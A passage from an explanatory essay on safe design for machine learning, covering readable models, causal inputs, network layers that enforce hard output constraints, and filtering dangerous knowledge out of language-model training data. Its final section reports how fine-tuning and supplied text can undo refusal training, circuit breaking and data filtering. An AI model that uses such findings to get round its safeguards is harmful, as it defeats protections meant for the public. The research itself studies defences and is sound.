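The asthma error is hard to correct. Caruana warns that removing the asthma variable from the data doesn't solve the problem, presumably because other inputs, such as wheezing, partly reveal who has asthma. He prefers to keep the variable and edit the finished model. But if the editors set the asthma term to zero, the model treats asthma patients like otherwise similar patients, even though their risk without prompt treatment is higher. To redraw the term, the editors need to know how much higher. They can't learn this from the hospital records,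 because doctors rarely left such patients without prompt treatment, so they have to rely on medical judgement or other studies.

### Accuracy and the set of good models

Readable models were not less accurate in the 2015 study, though Varshney accepted that they might be. Caruana and colleagues also tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using a much larger dataset. The table gives the AUC for both tasks.

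| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves plus pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many small models in sequence) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The model with curves and pairs did best on pneumonia and practically tied for first place on the other task, where it had 4,456 terms. For that task, the researchers examined the model's predictions for three patients, looking at the six terms that added most to each patient's risk, and did not try to go through the whole model. An expert who spent one minute on every term would need 74 hours to check them all for dangerous patterns. The model is readable in that someone can explain any one prediction, but Varshney's third step requires people to find bad patterns before the model is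 used on patients.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a general reason why readable models can do so well. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman claimed that accurate models generally have to be complex. In the same paper, he observed that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, which he named the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that this effect undermines Breiman's claim.

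Rudin's explanation begins with noise, the chance variation in outcomes that the inputs don't account for. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, for example. A very flexible model fits some of this noise and then does worse on new cases, so modellers have to use simpler families of functions. Many models in those families score about the same. If the set of good models is large enough, it probably contains a simple one, because a simple function can often approximate a complicated one closely. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. She includes additive curves and carefully optimised decision trees, whereas she thinks Breiman had in mind only linear models and the cruder trees that computers could find at the time.

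Rudin's main historical example is credit scoring. In a 2001 reply to Breiman, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit models at Fair Isaac, reported that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed the same on test data. His readable scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm and cites similar results from newer credit data.

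Hoadley's report is one practitioner's account, and his colleague's network was tiny by current standards. Together with the hospital results, though, it is good evidence that readable models lose little accuracy on noisy tabular data. Readability may even improve accuracy. Rudin's team predicted manhole fires in New York from records that went back to the 1880s, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the simpler models, so they could point out faults in the data, and the predictions improved.

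The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and language. Rudin calls such data non-noisy because the input determines the answer. For example, an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. Complex neural networks dominate in these fields, and she accepts that the Rashomon effect may not be as strong there. The forklift's pedestrian detector works on images, so its makers can't count on finding a simple model that is equally good.

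Two equally accurate models can differ in safety, even on noisy data. Developers score all the candidates on the same data, so the best ones may share a quirk. In the pneumonia project, the written rules, the logistic regression and the later curves had all learned that asthma was protective.

### A readable layer in a language model

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the AI developer Guide Labs published their attempt to make a language model readable. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

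They first built a vocabulary of concepts, using software that extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. The software then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text with these concepts. Next, they added a layer between the main network and its output that expresses the network's internal state as a sum of concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the named concepts don't cover. The score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. A user can see which concepts raised a token's score, and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

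To measure the layer's effect on performance, the team trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer imposed a small penalty that stayed the same as scale increased. Larger models also identified the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the layer and the difference in computing power, so the scaling experiments are better evidence of the layer's effect.

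This is strong evidence against the belief that only opaque language models can be capable, but it only partly satisfies Varshney's third step. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. Most of the others determine which concepts apply to a text, through a process that nobody can read as a rule. Suppose the model is screening insurance claims and the concept of fraud makes it more likely to reject one. An investigator can see that influence but still has to find out why the model associated the claim with fraud. Steerling-8B can help by tracing an output back to input words and training documents, but this is more useful for investigating a known failure than for checking in advance that no dangerous pattern exists.

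### Whether readers notice mistakes

Varshney's third step also assumes that people who can read a model will spot what is wrong with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a related assumption in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models all made identical predictions but varied in their number of inputs and in whether participants could see how the model worked.

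People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following the model when that would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see inside it were worse at noticing and correcting the error. The researchers think these participants had too much information to take in.

The experiments were large and preregistered, so the result deserves some weight. But the participants judged individual predictions, while Varshney needs someone to examine the general rule before anyone uses the model. These tasks call for different skills, and a doctor may miss that one patient's score is too low but still see at once that a curve showing asthma as protective is wrong. The doctors in the pneumonia project also had medical training and time to discuss the rule in a meeting.

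The pneumonia project is weak evidence in the other direction, since it is a single success and nobody knows how many dangerous patterns the experts overlooked. The original team had readable models, yet at least two such patterns, for chest pain and chronic lung disease, went unrecognised for about twenty years. Caruana says the rule-learning program produced no rule about chest pain, so the doctors had none to question.

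A developer could test reviewers by planting known faults in a readable model and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found eight out of ten, the developer could roughly estimate that they would miss a fifth of real faults, although they might miss more if real faults are subtler than the planted ones.

### Causal features on new populations

The fourth step doesn't require anyone to interpret the model. Many researchers expect causal relationships to be more stable than other patterns. Smoking should damage patients' lungs whichever hospital treats them, whereas the link between a disease and a billing code may change from one hospital to the next. A model that uses only causal features should therefore lose less accuracy in new places.

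Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on those groups and on a different one. For example, they trained models to predict income using data from parts of the United States outside New England, then tested them on New England.

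The researchers sorted the inputs using published research and, for some hospital tasks, advice from a medical practitioner. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the input. Education and past smoking met this test for diabetes. A broader set also included inputs such as obesity, which contributes to diabetes but can result from its treatment. High blood pressure was in neither set because diabetes raises the risk of it.

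In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input had the best accuracy on both the familiar and the new groups, within the margin of error. They also lost no more accuracy than the other models when moved to a new group. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome for everybody. Algorithms designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the broader set of inputs. In a task that predicted whether students would answer a question correctly, accuracy at new schools improved when the researchers removed the input for the skill being tested, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause.

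The strict causal sets were sometimes very small. In two intensive care tasks, they contained 5 of 7,491 inputs, which may partly explain their poor performance. The broader sets avoided most of this problem but gave no advantage either. In case they had misjudged some inputs, Nastl and Hardt tried removing single inputs from the causal sets and adding single inputs to the broader ones, and their conclusion held.

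They point out that their findings don't contradict the theory. The theory guarantees protection in the worst case, where the inputs may change by any amount, and assumes that the data include every direct cause. Real datasets seldom meet these conditions. They suggest that causal methods might still help in predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital.

The pneumonia case also shows a limit of their test for safety purposes. Average accuracy on a new group can't detect a pattern that becomes harmful only when doctors use the model to change who receives care. Hospitals across the project followed the same policy on asthma, so the dangerous pattern would have improved accuracy at a new hospital too.

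Choosing causal inputs would not have removed the problem either. Asthma affects a patient's chance of surviving pneumonia, so a designer who followed Varshney's fourth step would have kept it. But asthma also led to intensive treatment, so the records show the combined effect of the disease and the treatment. To fix this with causal methods, the designer would have to estimate what happens to asthma patients who don't get the treatment, which is much harder than choosing inputs.

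### When stable inputs help

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, June 2026) analyses when causal knowledge helps a developer who has plenty of old data and a few labelled examples from the new population. It illustrates the problem with a simplified model of skin cancer.

Suppose a disease score Y is the sum of two causes and random noise. Each of two symptoms equals Y plus its own independent noise, and every noise term has a variance of 1. The causes alone predict Y with an expected squared error of 1. Each symptom is an equally reliable estimate of Y, so a model that averages all three estimates has an expected squared error of 1/3. Suppose the model is then used on a population with a different range of skin tones, where one symptom reads t units higher for the same Y. The average rises by t/3, which adds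 t²/9 to the expected squared error.

| Shift t | All inputs | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the shift is small, a model that uses every input performs best, as Nastl and Hardt found in practice. Dropping the unstable symptom improves performance once t exceeds about 1.2. A model that uses only the causes outperforms the full model once t reaches about 2.4, but it always performs worse than one that also keeps the stable symptom. Varshney's rule of excluding everything non-causal is therefore stricter than necessary. Excluding only the inputs whose relationship to the outcome will change is enough, if the designer knows which ones those are.

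Examples from the new population can help settle that question, which old data alone can't. For linear models with ample old data, Kostin and colleagues proved that choosing the better of two candidates takes a number of new examples roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their expected errors. With far fewer examples, no method can reliably do as well as the better candidate. In the skin cancer example, the expected errors of the full model and the one with the stable symptom differ by 0.83 at t = 3. At t = 1 they differ by only 0.06, so choosing between the models takes about 15 times as many examples, though a wrong choice also adds much less error.

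Real systems can be harder to analyze. On gene activity data, a standard test for stable sets of inputs accepted none, because too many unmeasured factors were involved. The researchers had to start from all 512 possible combinations of inputs.

This is encouraging for a developer who knows where the model will be deployed and can collect a few dozen cases there. It is less helpful for unforeseen changes, since no examples of them exist yet.

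### Whether the hazard is gone

A readable model makes a hazard easier to find, but the hazard remains until someone recognises it and makes the right correction. If nobody looks at the asthma curve, a hospital using the model will send home the same patients as it would using a neural network that has learned the same pattern. Helium, by contrast, prevents a gas fire even if nobody on the airship knows that hydrogen burns.

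Varshney could reply that his definition of safety includes reducing epistemic uncertainty, and that reading a model does this. It does, but so do audits and tests, and he classes audits as procedural safeguards. It seems more accurate to say that a readable model makes a much better audit possible. For noisy tabular data, where a readable model loses little or no accuracy, the better audit is reason enough to prefer one.

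Leaving out an input is closer to using helium, because it works even if nobody has thought about the danger. But other inputs may reveal the same information, and removing too much is also hazardous. In the pneumonia data, a model with so little information that it predicted survival for everyone would be right for 89% of patients, but following its predictions would mean sending home the 11% who died.

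The pneumonia researchers could also have limited what the model was allowed to decide. If it could only recommend admitting patients whom doctors would otherwise have sent home, asthma patients would still have gone to intensive care, whatever the model had learned about them. This would also have protected patients from similar undiscovered patterns. But it would have meant more hospital stays, which the project was meant to reduce.

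## Architectures that cannot give a forbidden output

The pneumonia researchers could have restricted what their model decided without knowing which patterns it had learned. Engineers can build a similar restriction into a neural network, so that it never produces a forbidden output, whatever it learns in training. They write the restriction as a hard constraint:

f(x) ∈ C(x) for every input x

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and C(x) is the set of outputs that the designers permit for that input. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², and the input includes the distance d to the nearest obstacle ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle at speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so C(x) contains every speed from zero to √(2 × 5 × d). If the obstacle is 20 m ahead, the limit is √200, or about 14.1 m/s.

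The constraint has to hold on inputs that look nothing like the training data and for any weights the network might have, even before training begins.

Ordinary network parts can enforce some simple constraints. A sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so doubling its output gives a speed command that never exceeds 2 m/s. The braking limit is harder to build in because it changes with the distance.

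### Penalties, proofs and monitors

Developers more often use a penalty, or soft constraint. They add a term to the training loss that grows with the size of each violation, such as λ × max(0, v − 14.1)² when the obstacle is 20 m away. Here λ sets how heavily violations count relative to accuracy. The penalty discourages violations on the training examples but does not rule them out on other inputs.

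In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) tested how well penalties work outside the range of the training data. They trained small networks on 50 points of a curve, with inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, and tested them on inputs between −2 and 2. The outputs had to stay out of certain regions. The largest violation averaged 3.16 for a plain network and 3.70 for one trained with a penalty. HardNet, which builds the constraint into the network, had no violations. Its mean squared error was also lower, at 0.16 compared with 1.85 for the plain network and 2.36 for the one trained with a penalty, partly because the constraints carried information about the range without data.

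Engineers can instead train a network normally and then try to prove that it satisfies the constraint, as researchers have done for the aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu. According to Min and Azizan, exact proof methods have not scaled to networks of practical size, and approximate methods may fail to confirm a property that is true. If the proof fails, engineers have to repair the network and try again.

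A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks outputs while the system is in use and overrides those it classifies as unsafe. Developers usually add it after training, so the network does not learn to stay within the monitor's limits. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, points out that monitors have no correct answer to check against during operation. Hard constraints have the same weakness because they also depend on sensor data.

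### How HardNet corrects an output

HardNet adds a final layer to an ordinary network. Let f be the network's raw output, which may be one number or several. The designers want aᵀf ≤ b, where a is a list of weights and b is a limit. The term aᵀf is a weighted sum, in which each output is multiplied by its weight. The layer returns

f − a × max(0, aᵀf − b) / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The calculation has three steps:

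1. Find the excess, aᵀf − b.
2. If the excess is zero or negative, leave f unchanged.
3. Otherwise, subtract just enough of a to bring the weighted sum down to b.

For the braking vehicle, f is a single speed, a is 1 and b is 14.1. If the network computes a speed of 16 m/s, the excess is 1.9 and the layer returns 14.1. The layer leaves a speed of 12 m/s unchanged.

The same formula works for several outputs. For example, a forklift's battery might supply at most 10 kW in total to a drive motor and a lift motor. Suppose the network outputs 7 kW for driving and 5 kW for lifting. Both weights are 1, the excess is 2 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the layer subtracts 1 kW from each output and returns 6 and 4, the permitted pair closest to the original.

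To handle several constraints, HardNet collects their weights as the rows of a matrix A, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each row. The layer then returns

f + A⁺ × [max(0, l − Af) − max(0, Af − u)]

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. Multiplying A by A⁺ gives the identity matrix, so each correction affects only its own constraint. A weighted sum that breaks a limit moves exactly to that limit, and the others stay the same.

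This rule does not always find the closest permitted output. Suppose the forklift's drive motor also has its own limit of 8 kW. The request of 7 and 5 kW satisfies that limit but exceeds the limit on total power. HardNet keeps the drive motor at 7 kW and cuts the lift motor to 3 kW, although 6 and 4 kW would satisfy both limits and be closer to the request. But HardNet needs only a direct formula, whereas finding the closest output generally takes a search.

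The method requires that every input have at least one permitted output and that no row of A be a linear combination of the other rows. The number of rows therefore cannot exceed the number of outputs.

### Training with the layer in place

Developers train the network with the layer attached, so the training loss depends on the corrected output. Min and Azizan tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. They used a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive where the vehicle is safe. They required that h never shrink faster than α × h, where α is a chosen constant. If h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α is 1 per second, a vehicle 4 m away may approach at up to 4 m/s, and a vehicle 1 m away at up to 1 m/s. For this type of vehicle, the rule is a linear constraint on the steering and speed commands.

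| Controller | Cost of the journey | Largest accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |
| Conventional controller with a safety filter | 948 | 0 |

HardNet's control cost was 8% higher than the penalty-trained network's but 45% lower than that of the conventional controller, the only other method with no violations. In the example that Min and Azizan plotted, the penalty-trained network appeared to avoid the obstacles and break only the more cautious barrier rule. However, nothing in its design ensures that it would avoid the obstacles from other starting points.

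A corrective layer can leave training with no signal about how to adjust the network's weights. The braking layer, for example, returns 14.1 m/s whether the network proposes 16 or 18, so a small change in the weights doesn't change the result. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) avoids this by mapping raw outputs to points inside the permitted set instead of onto its edge. The network can then only approach the edge, which is a drawback when the best output lies on it.

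### What the approximation theorem promises

A constraint could make a network useless. For example, a vehicle that never moves satisfies the braking limit. Min and Azizan therefore proved a universal approximation theorem for HardNet. Large enough ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. By this theorem, HardNet can do the same for any such function that satisfies the constraints, provided its two requirements are met and A varies continuously with the input.

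The proof relies on the fact that the layer does not change permitted outputs, so it would leave a target function that satisfies the constraints unchanged. The layer can also increase the distance between the network's raw output and the target by at most a limited factor, and with a single constraint it never increases that distance. Therefore, if the raw output is close enough to the target, it remains close after correction.

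The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also does not establish how large the network must be, how much data the developers need, or whether the constraints are the right ones. Experiments are better evidence of practical accuracy. In one, HardNet learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. It satisfied every constraint and came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's result, in less than a hundredth of the time.

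### Constraints that HardNet cannot handle

Researchers published three extensions of the method in the spring and early summer of 2026. HardNet's formula needs linear constraints, but some boundaries, such as the edge of a round obstacle, are curved. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, April 2026) replaces each curved boundary with a straight one that matches it near the current output, takes a HardNet step, and repeats from the new point. It also damps the steps, because an undamped step has to move parallel to the boundaries of the constraints that already hold. When those boundaries are curved, this can keep the output from ever reaching the permitted set.

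HardNet++ proves that, under certain conditions on the constraints, the violations shrink towards zero as the correction steps continue. A small violation may remain after any fixed number of steps, so the method satisfies a constraint only to within a tolerance. In the main experiment, the network planned ten moves for a vehicle avoiding an ellipse, a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints. The experiment used 100 starting positions and 500 correction steps per plan. The plans' objective values, where lower is better, were on average 1.4% higher than those from a conventional solver, compared with 25% higher for a penalty-trained network.

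The obstacle rule required a quantity to be at least 1, but in the worst case it was about 0.994, which is just inside the ellipse. The planned motion also deviated from the vehicle's equations of motion by up to 0.058 in a single step. A designer could allow for such errors by enlarging the obstacle slightly, but would need a bound on the worst error for all starting positions, which 100 tests cannot provide. The repeated steps can also use a lot of computing time and memory. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) tries to reduce both by screening the constraints.

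*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) keeps to linear constraints but allows any number of them. A robot with two outputs, speed and turning rate, may have to respect more constraints than HardNet can handle. CAffNet considers the constraints in small groups and computes a candidate output on the boundary of each group. It discards every candidate that breaks another constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. A second trained network helps choose where on a boundary the candidate lies. With two outputs and ten constraints there are 55 groups to check, but the number can grow exponentially in larger problems.

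In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past three obstacles while keeping within limits on its position and commands. CAffNet broke no constraints. HardNet, which the researchers ran outside its stated requirements, and a penalty-trained network each broke 2.6% of them, and both hit obstacles in the plotted example. CAffNet's average cost was about twice that of either other network. This difference probably overstates how much safety adds to the cost, since the other two saved effort by taking forbidden routes.

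When CAffNet's layer was added to a network already trained without it, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. This supports training with the layer in place.

CAffNet's reported gain in accuracy is less convincing. In a curve-fitting test, its best version had a mean squared error of 0.0012, compared with 0.0045 for the penalty-trained network. But the penalty-trained network's error had a standard deviation of 0.0057 across the five runs, which is larger than the difference. In an optimisation test, CAffNet ran about 20 times faster than a conventional solver but more than 700 times slower than HardNet, which violated nearly all the equality constraints by small amounts.

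Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, had already found another way around HardNet's limit on the number of constraints. They blend the output of an accurate network with that of a simple "safe network", designed in advance to satisfy the constraints over the whole stated range of inputs. If the accurate network proposes 16 m/s, the safe one proposes 10 and the limit is 14.1, the blend gives the safe network just under a third of the weight. The designers must find the safe network first, and the method looks only for linear ones.

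The set of permitted outputs can also consist of separate pieces. A vehicle heading for a pillar can steer left or right, but the average of the two leads straight into it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, June 2026) divides the permitted set into pieces with flat sides. A second network estimates which piece is nearest to the raw output, and the final layer moves the output into that piece. If the estimate is wrong, the vehicle may take a worse route, but the output still satisfies the constraint.

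In one test, ShardNet had to imitate a given controller for a point mass moving along a line, while keeping the mass within a permitted set of positions and speeds. ShardNet's loss was 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a method that repairs an unsafe network after training. A network trained only to imitate the controller had almost no loss but often let the mass leave the permitted set.

In another test, a learned function marked the states from which the system could remain safe. Chung and Kousik formally verified two versions of this function, and none of ShardNet's simulated journeys from 3,000 starting points broke a constraint with either one. Their improved verification method also produced a safe set three times as large as an earlier method did. With an unverified version, 0.667% of the journeys were unsafe. That rate may be acceptable for some uses, but a hard constraint was meant to remove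 the need to rely on error rates measured in tests. Sometimes ShardNet could find no permitted action, and Chung and Kousik recommend a backup controller for those cases. They have so far applied the method only to low-dimensional examples like this one.

### Networks whose output can only rise

Designers sometimes know only the direction in which an output should change as an input rises. A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, guarantee this in two steps. They limit the weights so that the output changes by at most λ for each unit of change in an input, then add λ times the input to the output. This shifts the range of possible slopes from between −λ and λ to between 0 and 2λ, so raising the input cannot lower the output.

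The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses such networks to decide which particle collisions to record. Its detector produces 4 terabytes of data a second, but the experiment can store only about a four-hundredth of that. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, explain that discarded events are lost for good. They required the network's score never to fall as certain measures of a particle's momentum and displacement rise, so that physicists can keep unusual events that go beyond the training data. In simulations, the network kept more of the highly displaced particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, though its performance still dipped at the extreme because other inputs were unconstrained. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron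 Collider* (2025) reports that the network also outperforms the decision trees it replaced.

A monotonic network could also have prevented the asthma error in the pneumonia project if its designers had required that a history of asthma never lower the predicted risk. But they would have needed to think of asthma, and of the patterns that the original team missed, before training.

### When the distance is wrong

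In the braking example, C(x) depends on the distance in the input, which may differ from the real distance. Suppose the obstacle is 20 m away but a learned sensor reports 40 m. The layer then permits speeds up to √(2 × 5 × 40), or 20 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s would satisfy the constraint, but even if the sensor corrected itself at once and the vehicle braked fully, it would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

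The braking rate is also an assumption. On a wet surface where the vehicle can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop from the permitted 14.1 m/s.

An obstacle can also appear too late for the vehicle to slow down in time. If a person steps out 5 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 14.1 m/s, the layer immediately lowers the network's speed command to 7.1 m/s, which satisfies the constraint. The vehicle needs another 15 m to slow to that speed, so its actual speed still violates the constraint.

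Many safety proofs in control engineering depend on similar assumptions. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) notes that most assume access to the system's true state, whereas real systems have to infer it from measurements. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) builds a bound on the measurement error into the safety constraint. For example, if the sensor's error never exceeds 5 m, the controller can treat a reading of 20 m as 15 m and limit the speed to 12.2 m/s.

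This works only if the bound is correct and fairly small. To cover the 20 m error in the example, the designers would have to subtract 20 m from every reading, and the vehicle could not move when an obstacle really was 20 m away. Good bounds are hardest to obtain where training data are sparse. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), which deals with measurements unlike the training data, describes the unknown error of learned perception as the central challenge.

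A guarantee therefore covers only constraints that a designer can write in terms of quantities the system has accurate values for. A designer can write a speed limit as a function of distance, but cannot easily write "report every pedestrian" as a condition on the pixels of an image. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not ensure that the constraints are complete or that the system model is accurate.

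*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) uses HardNet's formula to choose among 8,640 possible courses of action. The layer gives zero probability to every option that is not on a certified list. The researchers had to construct this list outside the layer, so a dangerous option that they certified by mistake would remain available.

### Built-in safeguard or removed hazard

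A corrective layer is arguably inherently safe design. It makes forbidden outputs impossible, so designers don't have to estimate how often they will occur. It is also part of the network, so there is no separate monitor that could lose its connection.

But the hazard in the braking example is a heavy vehicle moving towards an obstacle, and the layer leaves that hazard in place. The motor can still drive the vehicle at 20 m/s if the sensor is wrong or somebody changes the software. The layer is in effect a software speed limit that varies with distance, which makes it a safeguard.

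In the CAffNet test where the robot got stuck, the layer enforced the same constraints whether the researchers added it before or after training. Training with the layer made the robot more useful. This could improve safety indirectly, because people are more likely to bypass a safeguard that stops a machine from doing its job.

Designers can make this safeguard stronger by giving it its own sensor. A layer that measures distance with a separate laser scanner would still limit the speed when the camera system fails, as long as the scanner detects the obstacle.

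A fixed limit comes closer to removing a hazard because it needs no sensor. If a dosing model's final layer cannot output more than 10 mg, its designers can fairly claim to have removed recommendations above that dose. The claim is narrow, since 10 mg may be too much for a child, and a doctor could still order more. A pump that holds only 10 mg and cannot be refilled during treatment would prevent a larger dose even if someone replaced the software.

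## Leaving capabilities out of a model or an agent

The pump that holds only 10 mg is an example of Kletz's rule that a plant cannot leak what it does not have. Developers of language models can follow the rule by leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email account, and developers can limit it by withholding the access it would need to do harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed applying the same idea to goals.

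More often, developers train a model on nearly everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes following a published specification of its behaviour. Refusal training is a safeguard rather than an inherently safe design, because the knowledge stays in the model. It is weakest in open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and nobody can recall the copies.

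### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject that its developers left out. They chose knowledge related to biological threats and measured it with questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. More than 90% passed at this point.
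2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it scored as dangerous.

The second stage keeps harmless documents that the word search flagged, such as a hygiene leaflet containing two of the terms. The filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, because the word search takes little computation and clears most documents.

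The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. They trained another model with the same main phase, but used both the word search and the classifier to filter the final phase, which removed only about 5% of its documents.

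The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. When they had to rate each answer to a biological question separately, they did no better than chance. When they could compare four answers, filtering still lowered their scores, but less than circuit breaking did, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text.

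Filtering showed its advantage when the researchers tried to undo it by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The researchers also fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biological questions didn't change. A customer could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident, but would be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on unrelated documents.

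### Information from outside the model

The main limitation of filtering is that a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions that were hard to answer without a short scientific abstract and easy with one. Given the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, so it complements filtering. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

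An agent with web search could find text that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. This is convincing for facts that anyone can look up, but less so when the hard part is understanding the search results, because filtering leaves the model's general ability to explain difficult text intact.

Filtering also seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made their models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text.

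The researchers also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biological questions. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the field to guess well on the tests.

### Finer filters and active suppression

A filter that removes whole documents must either keep a page with one dangerous paragraph or discard the entire page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve ability in biology, the subject closest to it. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did.

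The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. This is encouraging for developers of larger models, though the most capable models are far larger than any they tested.

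Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, a model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions. A model ignorant of medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising the questions it should refuse, but they think it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

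In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering. The researchers removed the 20% of the training text that was most medical, then used some of it as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle column gives how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The last column gives the increase in loss on biology questions, which the researchers wanted to keep small.

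| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Added loss on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 0.59 |

Suppression made filtering about 20 times harder to undo, with a modest further loss of biology ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that all these amounts are small. They also pretrained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

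These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, which look much better, because the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Deep Ignorance tested whether models could answer questions, and its models were nearly seven times as large. Neither experiment measured how much fine-tuning would make a model useful to someone with bad intentions.

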